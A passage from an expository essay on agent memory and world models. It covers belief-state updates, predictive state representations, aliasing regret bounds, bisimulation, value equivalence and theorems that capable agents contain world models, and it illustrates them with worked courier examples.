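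The frame-dependence of goals is harder to deal with. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which an observer could describe as having that as its goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. An observer cannot identify a goal from behaviour alone without some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Robbie's designers can point to the target map in its program, but an animal may have no such component, so anyone who enters its goal in a global record must first choose a principle for identifying that goal.

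## What an agent's memory must keep

Once a designer has set the boundary between an agent and its environment, the agent can base its decisions only on its history of actions and observations. That history grows with every step and never repeats. An agent that stored all of it would eventually run out of memory, and it could never learn from having been in the same situation before. It needs a summary that it can update from its latest action and observation without rereading the rest.

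### The belief state

If the agent knows the laws of its world, its belief state is such a summary. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits this result to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Kaelbling and colleagues give the rule for updating it. Suppose an agent with belief state b takes action a and then observes o. Its new probability for each world state s′ is

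b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after a has led to s′. The sum is the probability that the action has led to s′, before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which that observation was likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

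"Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" gives the example of an agent in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognises when it gets there, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the end of the corridor blocks a move, the agent stays where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so the probabilities for these squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

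The agent has seen only blank squares, yet it is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end. If it had moved west twice and seen the same blank squares, it would be 90% sure that it was on square 1. So the agent's memory must reflect its actions as well as its observations.

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic for the history. Given its current belief state, an agent could not learn more about the current world state or earn more reward by using further details of its past. The single most probable state is not sufficient, because an agent has to know how lost it is to judge whether it may need to ask for directions or look for a landmark.

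This sufficiency depends on T and O being correct. It also depends on the modeller's choice to centre the description on one agent, much as Lewis centres a world on one person. In the corridor, the "world state" is just the square the agent is on. Two robots there could use the same formula with the same T and O, but each would have to apply it to its own moves and observations.

### When looking is unreliable

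In the couriers' second case, looking behind the doors always revealed where the parcel was. Suppose instead that each look gives the right answer 85% of the time, like listening for the tiger, and that errors are independent. The parcel is on the left. Both couriers know it was equally likely to be on either side, and each has had two free looks on the way in. Courier 1's looks both indicated "left". Courier 2 got one "left" and one "right".

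Since looking doesn't move the parcel, the update only has to weigh the reports. For courier 1, the probability of "left" is

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

For courier 2 the two reports cancel out, and the probability is back to 0.5.

Opening the left door is now worth about 9.7 to courier 1. Another look would reduce its reward by 1 and couldn't change its choice, because even after a report of "right" the left door would still have a 0.85 probability of being correct, so it should open the left door. Courier 2 would average 5 by guessing. If it looks once more and follows the report, it will be right 85% of the time and average 8.5 − 1 = 7.5, so it should look. The world state, the goal and the formula are the same for both couriers, and only the reports differ.

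The formula gives the correct probability only if the reliability it assumes is correct. If the looks were right only 65% of the time, two reports of "left" would justify a probability of only 0.78, and courier 1 would be overconfident even though its arithmetic was correct.

### Carrying less than the whole belief

Each courier needs to remember only the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports, not their order or total. Each "left" report multiplies the odds in favour of the left door by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, and each "right" report divides them by the same amount. A courier with five "left" reports and three "right" reports therefore has the same belief as a courier with two "left" reports and no "right" reports.

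Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy for their tiger problem also reduces to a count. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. They draw this policy as a plan graph, in which each node specifies an action and each possible observation points to the next node. The agent only has to remember its current node, and it never calculates a probability while acting. A counter from −2 to 2 is enough, so five memory states replace a belief that could in principle be any number between 0 and 1.

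The counter must be larger when the evidence is less reliable, so a simple world with poor sensors can require a large memory. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the agent had to hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other, which requires a counter that runs from −5 to 5. They also point out that the size of the problem sets no known limit on the size of the best plan graph.

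Updating a belief is usually much easier than finding the best policy for it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds explicit belief states to language models, gives the standard results. Exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is very unlikely. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Designers can therefore use the belief state as a standard for judging memories more often than they can build it and use it exactly.

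### Predictions instead of hidden states

A belief state assigns probabilities to things the agent may never observe directly. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) replaces these probabilities with predictions about the agent's own future observations. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "look, and get the report 'left'". The prediction for a test is the probability that the agent will get the test's observations if it takes the test's actions. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests, from which the agent can calculate the prediction for any other test.

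While the couriers are still looking, one test is enough. If b is the probability that the parcel is on the left, the next look will indicate "left" with probability 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b). That probability is about 0.83 for courier 1 and 0.5 for courier 2. It determines b, so a courier could store 0.83 instead of 0.97 and have the same information, without any internal symbol for the parcel's location.

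Littman and colleagues give the example of a system with five hidden positions in a row and two actions. "Float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" moves it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. Right after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. The probability of a 1 on reset drops to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats.

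An agent that remembers only its last k steps can't model this system exactly, whatever k is, because the last reset may have been more than k steps ago. A belief state over the five positions can model it exactly, and so can the predictions for just two tests, "reset and see 1" and "float, see 0, then reset and see 1". The values of these predictions are always two neighbouring numbers in the sequence above. Each such pair either occurs at only one point in the sequence or, far enough along, determines the next pair.

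The update again follows from the rules of probability. After action a and observation o, the new prediction for a test is the old probability of getting o and then passing the test, divided by the old probability of getting o. In the example, floating always gives a 0, so the divisor is 1, and the new prediction for "reset and see 1" after a float equals the old prediction for "float, see 0, then reset and see 1".

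Two tests are enough here only if the agent can use a nonlinear rule to update them; with linear rules, it needs five. Littman and colleagues prove that a linear version never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent model has hidden states. They speculated that such representations would be easier to learn, since an agent can check a prediction about what it will see next but can't check a label such as "hidden position 4". Singh, Littman and colleagues later introduced the first learning algorithm for them in *Learning Predictive State Representations*.

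Predictive states fit the idea of an agent's own perspective unusually well, because each entry is a prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. But they leave out the agent's goal. Littman and colleagues studied prediction without control and did not include rewards. An agent's predictions could be perfect and still miss a distinction that matters for its goal, as in Ay and Löhr's example of the sensor. A designer can fix this by adding the reward to the quantities the agent must predict.

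### From sufficient to necessary

These results show that a belief state, or an equivalent set of predictions, is enough for an agent to succeed, but an agent might also succeed without either. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) aims to prove that something of the kind is necessary, by showing that agents without the right internal distinctions must perform badly.

Nayebi's tests are slightly more general than those of Littman and colleagues. A test T consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set W of possible observation sequences. The test succeeds if what the agent observes when those actions are carried out is in W, and p is the probability of success after history h. The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, the environment runs the actions, and the agent wins if its bet was right. The margin m is the distance between p and ½, so when the margin is large, one bet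 is much more likely to win than the other.

The best possible bet wins with probability ½ + m. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its chance of winning falls by 2mw. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of the best achievable success that the agent loses, which is

δ = 2mw ÷ (½ + m) = 4mw ÷ (1 + 2m).

A wrong bet therefore produces little regret when the test is close to a coin toss and a lot when the test is clear. If the test has a margin of at least γ, the regret is at least c(γ) = 4γ ÷ (1 + 2γ).

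The predictive-modelling theorem uses an agent's average regret to limit how often it can bet wrong. If the average regret is at most δ̄, and a fraction q of the agent's tests have a margin of at least γ, then its average probability of a wrong bet on those tests is at most δ̄ ÷ (q × c(γ)). For example, suppose the average regret is 0.05 and half the tests have a margin of at least 0.4, so that one outcome is at least 90% likely. Then c(0.4) = 1.6 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.89, and the average probability of a wrong bet on those tests is at most 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.89), or about 11%.

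Nayebi concludes that good performance selects for a predictive world model, meaning any internal mechanism that can determine or approximate the tests' probabilities. The mathematics supports a more modest reading, that an agent that does well at a set of bets must mostly bet the right way. This is unsurprising in itself, and the theorem's importance depends on the range of the bets. If they cover many possible courses of action after many different histories, an agent that gets nearly all of them right must contain something that tracks what those actions would lead to after those histories.

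### What it costs to merge two histories

The theorem about memory has more direct consequences for design because it quantifies aliasing. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the right bets on some test are opposite after them, with a margin of at least γ each way. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both histories will bet the same way after each, or randomise with the same probabilities.

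Choosing at random doesn't help the agent, just as it didn't help the couriers who both had to use one rule for two destinations. Suppose the agent bets "yes" with probability x after either history. The agent is wrong with probability 1 − x after the history where "yes" is right, and with probability x after the one where "no" is right. The average of these is ½, whatever x is. Each wrong bet produces regret of at least c(γ), so the average regret over the two histories is at least c(γ) ÷ 2.

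To get the full result, draw a pair of histories and a test at random. The aliased mass is the probability that the agent's memory merges the pair *and* that the test calls for opposite bets with margins of at least γ. Nayebi proves that

average regret ≥ aliased mass × c(γ) ÷ 2.

With γ = 0.4 and an aliased mass of 0.5, average regret is at least 0.5 × 0.89 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.22. The agent loses at least 22% of the success it could have had, however well it uses the memory it has.

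For example, a courier that remembers only its latest report can't distinguish "left, left" from "right, right, right, left", because both end in "left". The parcel is 97% likely to be behind the left door after the first history, but only 3% likely after the second. If the courier always bets on the left door, it has no regret after the first history and regret of about 0.97 after the second, for an average of 0.48. With γ = 0.4, the theorem guarantees an average regret of at least 0.44.

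The proof doesn't require the agent to be optimal or deterministic, or to use probabilities internally. But the setting is artificial in some ways. The world has finitely many hidden states, the agent is told which test it faces, its bet doesn't affect the world, and the environment then carries out the actions for it. Nayebi argues that the separate bet loses no generality, since any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting.

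A more serious limitation is that the result depends on which tests the agent faces. If W nearly always happened, an agent could always bet on it and do well with no memory. Nayebi excludes such cases by assuming that clear tests come up often enough for each answer, and accepts that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

The theorem also compares only histories that end in the same observation. If a courier chalks a mark on a door after each look and can see the marks, its histories end in different observations. It can then act well with very little internal memory, because the marks store the information it needs. So the result shows that successful agents need information about their past, and that their memory must supply it if their current observation doesn't.

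### What single bets cannot reveal

Even perfect bets show only whether each probability is above or below ½. Nayebi proves this with a simple world in which a hidden fact is 0 with probability r > ½ and 1 otherwise. After the first step, the agent observes the fact repeatedly, and its actions change nothing. Before that step, every test has a probability of 0, 1 − r, r or 1, and the best bet is "yes" if a run of 0s would pass the test and "no" if it wouldn't. An agent should therefore make the same bets whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, even though it should have different expectations in the two worlds, so its bets can't reveal that difference.

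Nayebi addresses this by offering the agent a choice between betting that the test will succeed and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. An agent that thinks the test is 70% likely to succeed should bet on the test when λ is 0.6 and take the ticket when λ is 0.8. Repeating the offer at K evenly spaced values of λ shows roughly where the agent switches. If its average regret on these choices is δ̄, the probabilities estimated this way have a mean squared error of at most 2δ̄ + 1 ÷ (4K²). With no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05 for ten values of λ, but the bound for a single value is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful.

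The couriers face a natural version of this choice. A courier that could only open a door would need to remember only which side was more likely. But it can also look first, which is worth at least 7.5. Opening the more likely door is worth 6 if the courier's belief is 0.6 and 9.7 if it is 0.97, so the courier also has to remember how confident it is. An agent that can gather information before acting therefore has to remember more than one that must act immediately.

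### What an agent may forget

A belief state can contain much more than an agent needs. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define the requirement in terms of the decisions the agent has to make. A summary of the history is an information state if it meets two conditions:

- It predicts the expected reward of each available action as well as the full history does.
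- It predicts its own next value, for each available action, as well as the full history does.

If a summary meets both conditions, some policy based on it provably does as well as the best policy based on the entire history. The first condition covers the immediate reward, and the second ensures that the agent will still have what it needs at the next step, and so at every later one. Neither requires the agent to predict its observations.

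Their example is a world with two parts that develop independently, in which the reward depends only on the first part. The agent can see both, but the first part alone is an information state. Suppose a television in the couriers' hallway is showing a film. To predict the next scene, a courier would have to remember the plot, so a memory designed to predict every observation would store it. But the courier can forget the film completely and still find the parcel, even though the film takes up most of what it sees.

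An agent can safely replace its observations with a summary only while the model that justified the summary holds. A courier that has reduced its reports to the number 2 can't revise that number sensibly if it later learns that the window was fogged during one of its looks, because it no longer knows what that look indicated. A summary that is sufficient for one agent's decisions can also leave out what a second agent needs. If both couriers received the same single report, each rightly believes "left" with probability 0.85. If courier 2 then treats courier 1's belief as independent evidence, it will move to 0.97, though there is still only one report. To combine their beliefs correctly, they need to know which observations each belief came from.

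*Epistemic Memory* (Ho, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a memory for an agent whose sensors change, such as a robot that might identify objects by colour in daylight but have to rely on depth or heat after dark. The memory has three parts: which possibilities the current observations can tell apart, how likely each group of possibilities they can't tell apart is, and how likely each possibility is within its group.

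An agent's memory must keep probabilities for distinctions its current sensor cannot make, because it may need them later. Suppose a robot is looking at a toy cat or a toy dog, made of either metal or fabric, and its probabilities are 0.6 for a metal cat, 0.1 for a fabric cat, 0.1 for a metal dog and 0.2 for a fabric dog. Its camera can distinguish only shapes, so it stores only "cat, 0.7". Then the camera fails, and the robot has to use a sensor that distinguishes only materials. If it splits each shape's probability equally between the two materials, it gets 0.5 for metal, whatever it believed about the shape. The original four probabilities would have given 0.7.

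Ho and colleagues prove that any fixed set of categories must cause some error when the distinctions an agent can make keep changing. A full belief state over all four toys would avoid the problem, so their argument is a warning about compression. An agent that may have different sensors later shouldn't discard distinctions merely because its present sensors can't detect them.

### When there is too little memory

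Most agents can't meet these conditions exactly. They may not know T and O, which they need to calculate a belief state, or they may not have enough memory to store one. A common shortcut is to keep only the last few observations and actions. Another is to train a recurrent neural network, which learns a rule for updating an internal state. Subramanian and colleagues observe that recurrent networks perform well on benchmarks, but they knew of no guarantee of how close to optimal either method's results would be. This matters because small errors in predicting one step ahead can lead to large errors over many steps.

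They propose an approximate information state, a summary that approximately meets the two conditions. They prove that a policy based on it is approximately optimal, with a limit on how much reward it can lose. An agent can also learn such a summary from data, without first knowing how its world works. During training, a designer can measure how well the summary predicts the reward and its own next value.

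An agent that needs to distinguish more situations than it has memory states has to merge some, and how much it loses depends heavily on which ones it merges. After their two free looks, the couriers can have two reports of "left", two of "right", or one of each. One bit can't distinguish all three cases. The table gives a courier's average reward if it makes the best use of each memory.

| What the memory distinguishes | Best use | Average reward |
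|---|---|---|
| All three positions | Open the indicated door, or look again if the reports conflict | 9.14 |
| Two "rights" from everything else | Open the right door after two "rights", and otherwise the left | 8.50 |
| Agreement from conflict | Look again in either case and follow the new report | 7.50 |

One of the two one-bit memories loses 0.64 and the other loses 1.64. The worse one merges "left, left" with "right, right", which call for confident and opposite choices. Nayebi's theorem penalises this kind of merger. The better one merges "left, left" with a pair of conflicting reports. If the courier only had to say which door hid the parcel, this merger would produce no regret, because either answer is equally good after conflicting reports. It still reduces the reward by 0.64, because the courier no longer knows when to look again. The real loss from a merger can therefore be larger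 than Nayebi's lower bound.

A designer who has to accept some aliasing should first merge histories that call for the same action, then those that rarely occur or for which a wrong action does little harm. That harm depends on the payoffs. The better one-bit courier opens the wrong door 15% of the time, which is tolerable when the wrong door is empty. If there were a tiger behind it and a penalty of 100, the same memory used in the same way would give an average payoff of −6.5.

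## How goals determine what an internal model must contain

The couriers could forget the film in the hallway because it never affected their reward. Similar reasoning applies to an agent's world model, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that different models may represent different parts of the world, in more or less detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. What is useful depends on the goal, so two agents with one narrow goal each can need quite different models of the same place, but this changes when each agent has to be ready for many goals.

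### Two maps of one storeroom

Suppose the couriers work in a storeroom with three rows and three columns of cells. They can try to move one cell north, south, east or west, and walls block any move out of the room. The floor is slippery, so every attempt to move east, even against the wall, has a 20% chance of also sliding the courier one cell north. The depot takes up the whole east column, and courier 1 gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. The clinic takes up the whole north row, and courier 2 gets the same reward for each step it spends there.

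Courier 1's row never affects its reward, so it can merge the three cells in each column and use a map with three states instead of nine. Courier 2 can merge the three cells in each row. The north-west and south-west corners are one state on courier 1's map but two on courier 2's. A map that predicts both rewards has to keep all nine cells separate.

The standard condition for a safe merger is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes a procedure that finds the groups by starting with all the states together and splitting them until the condition holds. For courier 1, the first split separates the east column, which has the reward, from the rest. The second separates the middle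 column from the west column, because a move east reaches the reward only from the middle. The condition then holds.

Their own example has four states and one action. If no state gives a reward, all four merge. If one state gives a reward, however small, it becomes a group of its own, and two of the others can merge only if they lead to it with exactly the same probability. Requiring an exact match is a weakness in practice. If a worn patch made eastward moves fail 1% more often in the south row, courier 1 could no longer merge the rows, though treating them alike would reduce its reward very little. Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance between states that combines differences in reward with differences in where the actions lead. They prove limits on how much the values of two states can differ when the distance between them is small.

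### Errors that do not matter

A courier's model could also cover all nine cells but leave out the slide. It would then predict the wrong cell after up to a fifth of eastward moves, but it would always predict the correct column, so courier 1 would lose nothing. Courier 2 would undervalue moving east. If the north row is worth 1 to it and the middle row 0.9, moving east from the middle row has an average value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, but the model predicts 0.9.

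Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise. A planner can work out how good a policy π is by starting with any estimate v of the value of each state and repeatedly applying an update called the Bellman operator:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action that π picks in state s, r(s, A) is the reward for that action, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and function from those sets. For courier 1, the models with and without the slide are value equivalent under every policy, as long as v depends only on the column.

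Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that pass this test, and Grimm and colleagues prove that eventually only the true model is left. Their bound shows how fast this could happen in the storeroom. The transition probabilities contain 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 free numbers, eight for each combination of a cell and an action. Suppose the test uses four policies that together try every action in every cell, and k functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Then at most 324 − 36k numbers remain free, which is 252 for two functions and none for nine. New goals bring new value functions, so when an agent has more goals, fewer inaccurate models generally pass the test.

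The paper also gives a reason to keep the model narrow when an agent has only one goal. If memory is limited, training a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that would have fit, because the training gives details irrelevant to the goal as much weight as relevant ones.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the test further. A model passes if it gives the correct value of every policy under the agent's actual reward. Many models can pass, and planning with any of them leads to an optimal policy. These models may be wrong about features that don't affect value, such as the background of an image. Under mild assumptions, training the game-playing program MuZero also pushes its model towards this kind of equivalence. A change to MuZero based on this connection slightly improved its scores on Atari games.

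### Goals that require no model

Even the three-state maps contain more than the couriers need. From every cell, it is optimal for courier 1 to go east and for courier 2 to go north, so neither needs to know its location. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents could produce all intelligent behaviour by responding directly to the world, without explicit representations.

The good regulator theorem, which people often cite against this view, proves much less than the title of the 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a ..." As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. This policy counts as a "model" only because it assigns an action to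 each state, so a policy of going east in every state would also count.

Success at a single goal reveals limited information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who initially considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal for some reward. In a world with n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits. In the storeroom that is 9 × 2 = 18 bits, because each of the 4⁹ = 262,144 policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. The observer learns which actions are better than others, but 18 bits are far too few to determine 288 probabilities precisely.

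Harwood and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on the implicit world model that optimal behaviour requires. The bound holds on average over all possible worlds, because most of those 262,144 policies follow no simple pattern. But a courier in this storeroom can store "always go east" in two bits, so a model can be unnecessary when the world is orderly and the goal is narrow.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

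Richens and colleagues prove that an agent must have an internal model if it can achieve a sufficiently rich set of goals. Their agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the agent's history and a goal and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot has to judge which alternative is more likely to work, so its choice reveals something about the world.

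The proof uses such either-or goals to measure one transition probability at a time. Suppose someone wants to find out how likely a courier is to slide when it moves east from the centre of the storeroom. They give the courier this goal:

- either start by going west, then try the eastward move from the centre 50 times and slide at most k times
- or start by going south, then try the same move 50 times and slide more than k times.

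The first action commits the courier to one alternative. A courier that always picks the likelier one will choose "more than k" when k is 9 or less and "at most k" when k is 10 or more. The switch near 10 out of 50 indicates a probability of about 0.2. The courier's first action under each goal is enough to estimate this probability, without looking inside the courier or letting it make the 50 attempts.

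The main theorem covers imperfect agents as well. Let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that it achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate from the agent's choices is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the possible error is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201, so making the goals about four times as deep halves the error. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must also have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals, though reaching the same accuracy takes about nine times the depth.

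The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, with δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the bound is also about 0.01, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. The theorem also assumes a finite world with fixed laws, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

The result depends on the depth of the agent's goals. A second theorem shows that it doesn't hold for purely myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever value a given transition probability takes. Its policy therefore doesn't reveal that probability, and the agent doesn't need to have learned it. A myopic agent may still have a world model, but its success doesn't prove that it has one.

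The paper tests the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed at 0.04 or below. The result is encouraging, but the world was tiny and the agents had learned from data about how it worked.

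The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the world's dynamics, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It also uses "a wide range of goals" in an unusual sense, since the proof needs only a small set of either-or goals about each transition. Harwood and colleagues find these goals unnatural compared with ordinary rewards. A courier could be very versatile by everyday standards without having to estimate how often it would slide in 50 attempts.

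### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided the failure rate δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible probability, and its choices reveal nothing. Below the limit, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than in the original theorem, with the possible error rising from 0.053 to about 0.079 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 201.

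Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that are enough for an agent with a deterministic policy. In the storeroom, such a goal might be "either slide on one attempt, or make s attempts in a row without sliding". If an optimal courier prefers the second alternative for s = 7 and the first for s = 8, the probability of a slide is between about 0.188 and 0.203. Longer sequences narrow the range further.

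The extension to partial observation is more surprising because it covers even worlds where every state looks the same to the agent. The either-or goals have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can move at random until it has made all the required attempts, and it may succeed without ever knowing where it was. But to choose the right first action, it must still know how likely the transition is.

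This depends on defining goals by the true states of the world, which the agent can't see. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, its best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from its choices. Cifuentes also suspects that penalising slow success might make the theorem false. So a capable agent with limited senses needs to know what its goals depend on, which may be only its own observations rather than the hidden world.

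### The same distinctions under different labels

Nayebi, whose memory theorem restricts which histories an agent can merge, also proves a version of the recovery result for fully observed worlds. This version allows random choices and requires only low average regret over the either-or goals, which is more realistic than requiring success at every one. But the guarantee is looser. With an average regret of 0.05 and 100 attempts per goal, the bound on the average error is about 0.24, plus a small term that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. More attempts don't remove the part of the 0.24 that comes from regret.

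In a corollary in the same paper, Nayebi proves that two agents must make the same internal distinctions if three conditions hold. Both agents face the same tests, their regret approaches zero, and each agent's memory is minimal, which means that it separates two histories only if some test clearly calls for different answers after them. The two memories then divide the histories into the same groups and differ only in how they label them.

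Suppose both couriers take two unreliable looks for the parcel and then face bets about where it is. One might store the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports (2, 0 or −2), and the other its probability for "left" (0.97, 0.5 or 0.03). Both memories distinguish the same three cases, though they use different numbers. The couriers can still be in different states at a given moment, because one may have seen "left, left" and the other "right, right".

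Real agents usually store more than the minimum, and the extra details can differ between agents. Their minimal memories should also differ if they face different tests. For example, if one courier only ever faced questions about columns and another only questions about rows, each one's minimal memory would cover only what it was asked about.

Agents that succeed at every goal can still have different internal models. Nayebi imagines a hidden coin toss that helps decide whether a light comes on when an agent presses one of two buttons. In one model, heads turns the light on whichever button the agent presses. In the other, heads turns it on after button 0 and tails turns it on after button 1. Both models give each button a 50% chance of turning on the light, so agents using them would do equally well. But if the agent presses button 0 and the light comes on, button 1 would also have worked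 under the first model, but not under the second.

### Models that are accurate in places

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that real agents will share only parts of a common model. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. If such a policy isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a deep enough goal at which it does worse than that rate allows. A non-optimal agent of this kind therefore can't stay within any one such failure rate over goals of every depth. This is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth.

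Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, its model of that transition must be accurate. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 51, their bound on the error is about 0.043, compared with 0.105 in the original theorem. The agent's model of other transitions may be badly wrong without affecting its success on those goals. An agent that shops online needs to know what happens when it submits the checkout form, but doesn't need to know anything about pages it never uses. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent has learned a known probability, but can't recover an unknown one from the agent's behaviour.

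A goal can also narrow an agent's model by limiting what the agent does. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the world contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit with a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and the agent gets an unreliable reading of the bit each time. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because an agent could leave the bit alone for any number of steps and get a slightly different belief from each new reading. A controller that always resets the bit after at most two such steps reaches only finitely many beliefs, so a model of what happens under that controller can be finite, but it doesn't cover what would happen if the controller behaved differently.

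Baltieri and colleagues also distinguish a model of how an agent's observations depend on its actions from a model of how its actions depend on its observations. Enough information for one need not be enough for the other. Even if both couriers had a perfect model of the storeroom, nobody could predict from it which way either would go.

### One map with a separate goal

An agent with a narrow goal can leave most of the world out of its model, but agents that must handle a wide range of goals tend to need the same model. For example, two couriers that must be ready to go to any cell in the storeroom can use the same nine-cell map. This counts against any version of the argument in which every agent needs its own model of how the world works.

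But the map doesn't tell a courier where to go. Richens and colleagues point out that a planner uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, while their own method uses a policy and its goals to find a world model. In both cases the goal is a separate input. Without it, their agent would have to respond in the same way to every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. The convergence results therefore refine the argument more than they limit it, by showing how small the part specific to each agent can be. Naming one of nine cells as the destination takes about 3.2 bits, and so does recording the courier's current cell. The shared model of the storeroom may contain up to 288 probabilities. (For a goal such as "keep yourself charged", the agent also needs to know which individual it is.)

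Designers can build this division into an agent. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that ordinary bisimulation works for only one reward. They train one encoder, ψ(s), that represents states in the same way for every goal, and another, φ(s, g), that represents the task of getting from state s to goal g. Training pushes the two towards the relation

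ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g),

so that a task is the difference between where the agent is and where it should be. In a storeroom without the slippery floor, going from the south-west corner to the centre and going from the centre to the north-east corner would both be "one east, one north". An agent that has learned to cut a carrot could use the same idea to cut a radish. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method did better than other ways of learning representations.

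Such a map is easiest to share between agents with similar bodies. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, separate what a robot can do in almost any task from what matters only in some. A robot arm can pick up a red block whenever nothing is on top of it, whether it is building a tower or clearing the table. Putting the red block on a blue one helps with the tower but may be useless for clearing the table. They prove that an agent that reliably achieves a set of intended results must have a partial model that covers them. In their simulated experiments, planning with only the actions likely to succeed earned higher rewards than planning with a full model. Two arms of the same kind could share this knowledge even with different jobs, but a robot without a gripper would need to know different things about the same blocks.

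The choice between a shared map and a tailored one therefore depends on how much memory an agent has and how likely its goals are to change. If courier 1 will only go to the depot, even a three-state map is more than it needs. If a dispatcher might later send the courier to a particular shelf in the middle row, the courier should record the rows from the start, because a map that merges them can't show which row the shelf is in.

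## Training an agent with information it will not have

Designers often train agents in simulation, where a program tracks every object. The finished agent will have only its own observations, but designers can also use the simulator's state during training. One common method trains two neural networks together. The actor is the policy that the agent will use. The critic estimates future reward, and the training program uses its estimates to score the actor's choices. Designers discard the critic after training, so giving it information that the actor lacks seems harmless. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues used a critic that received the simulator's state to train robots that work from camera images, and many designers have copied the idea.

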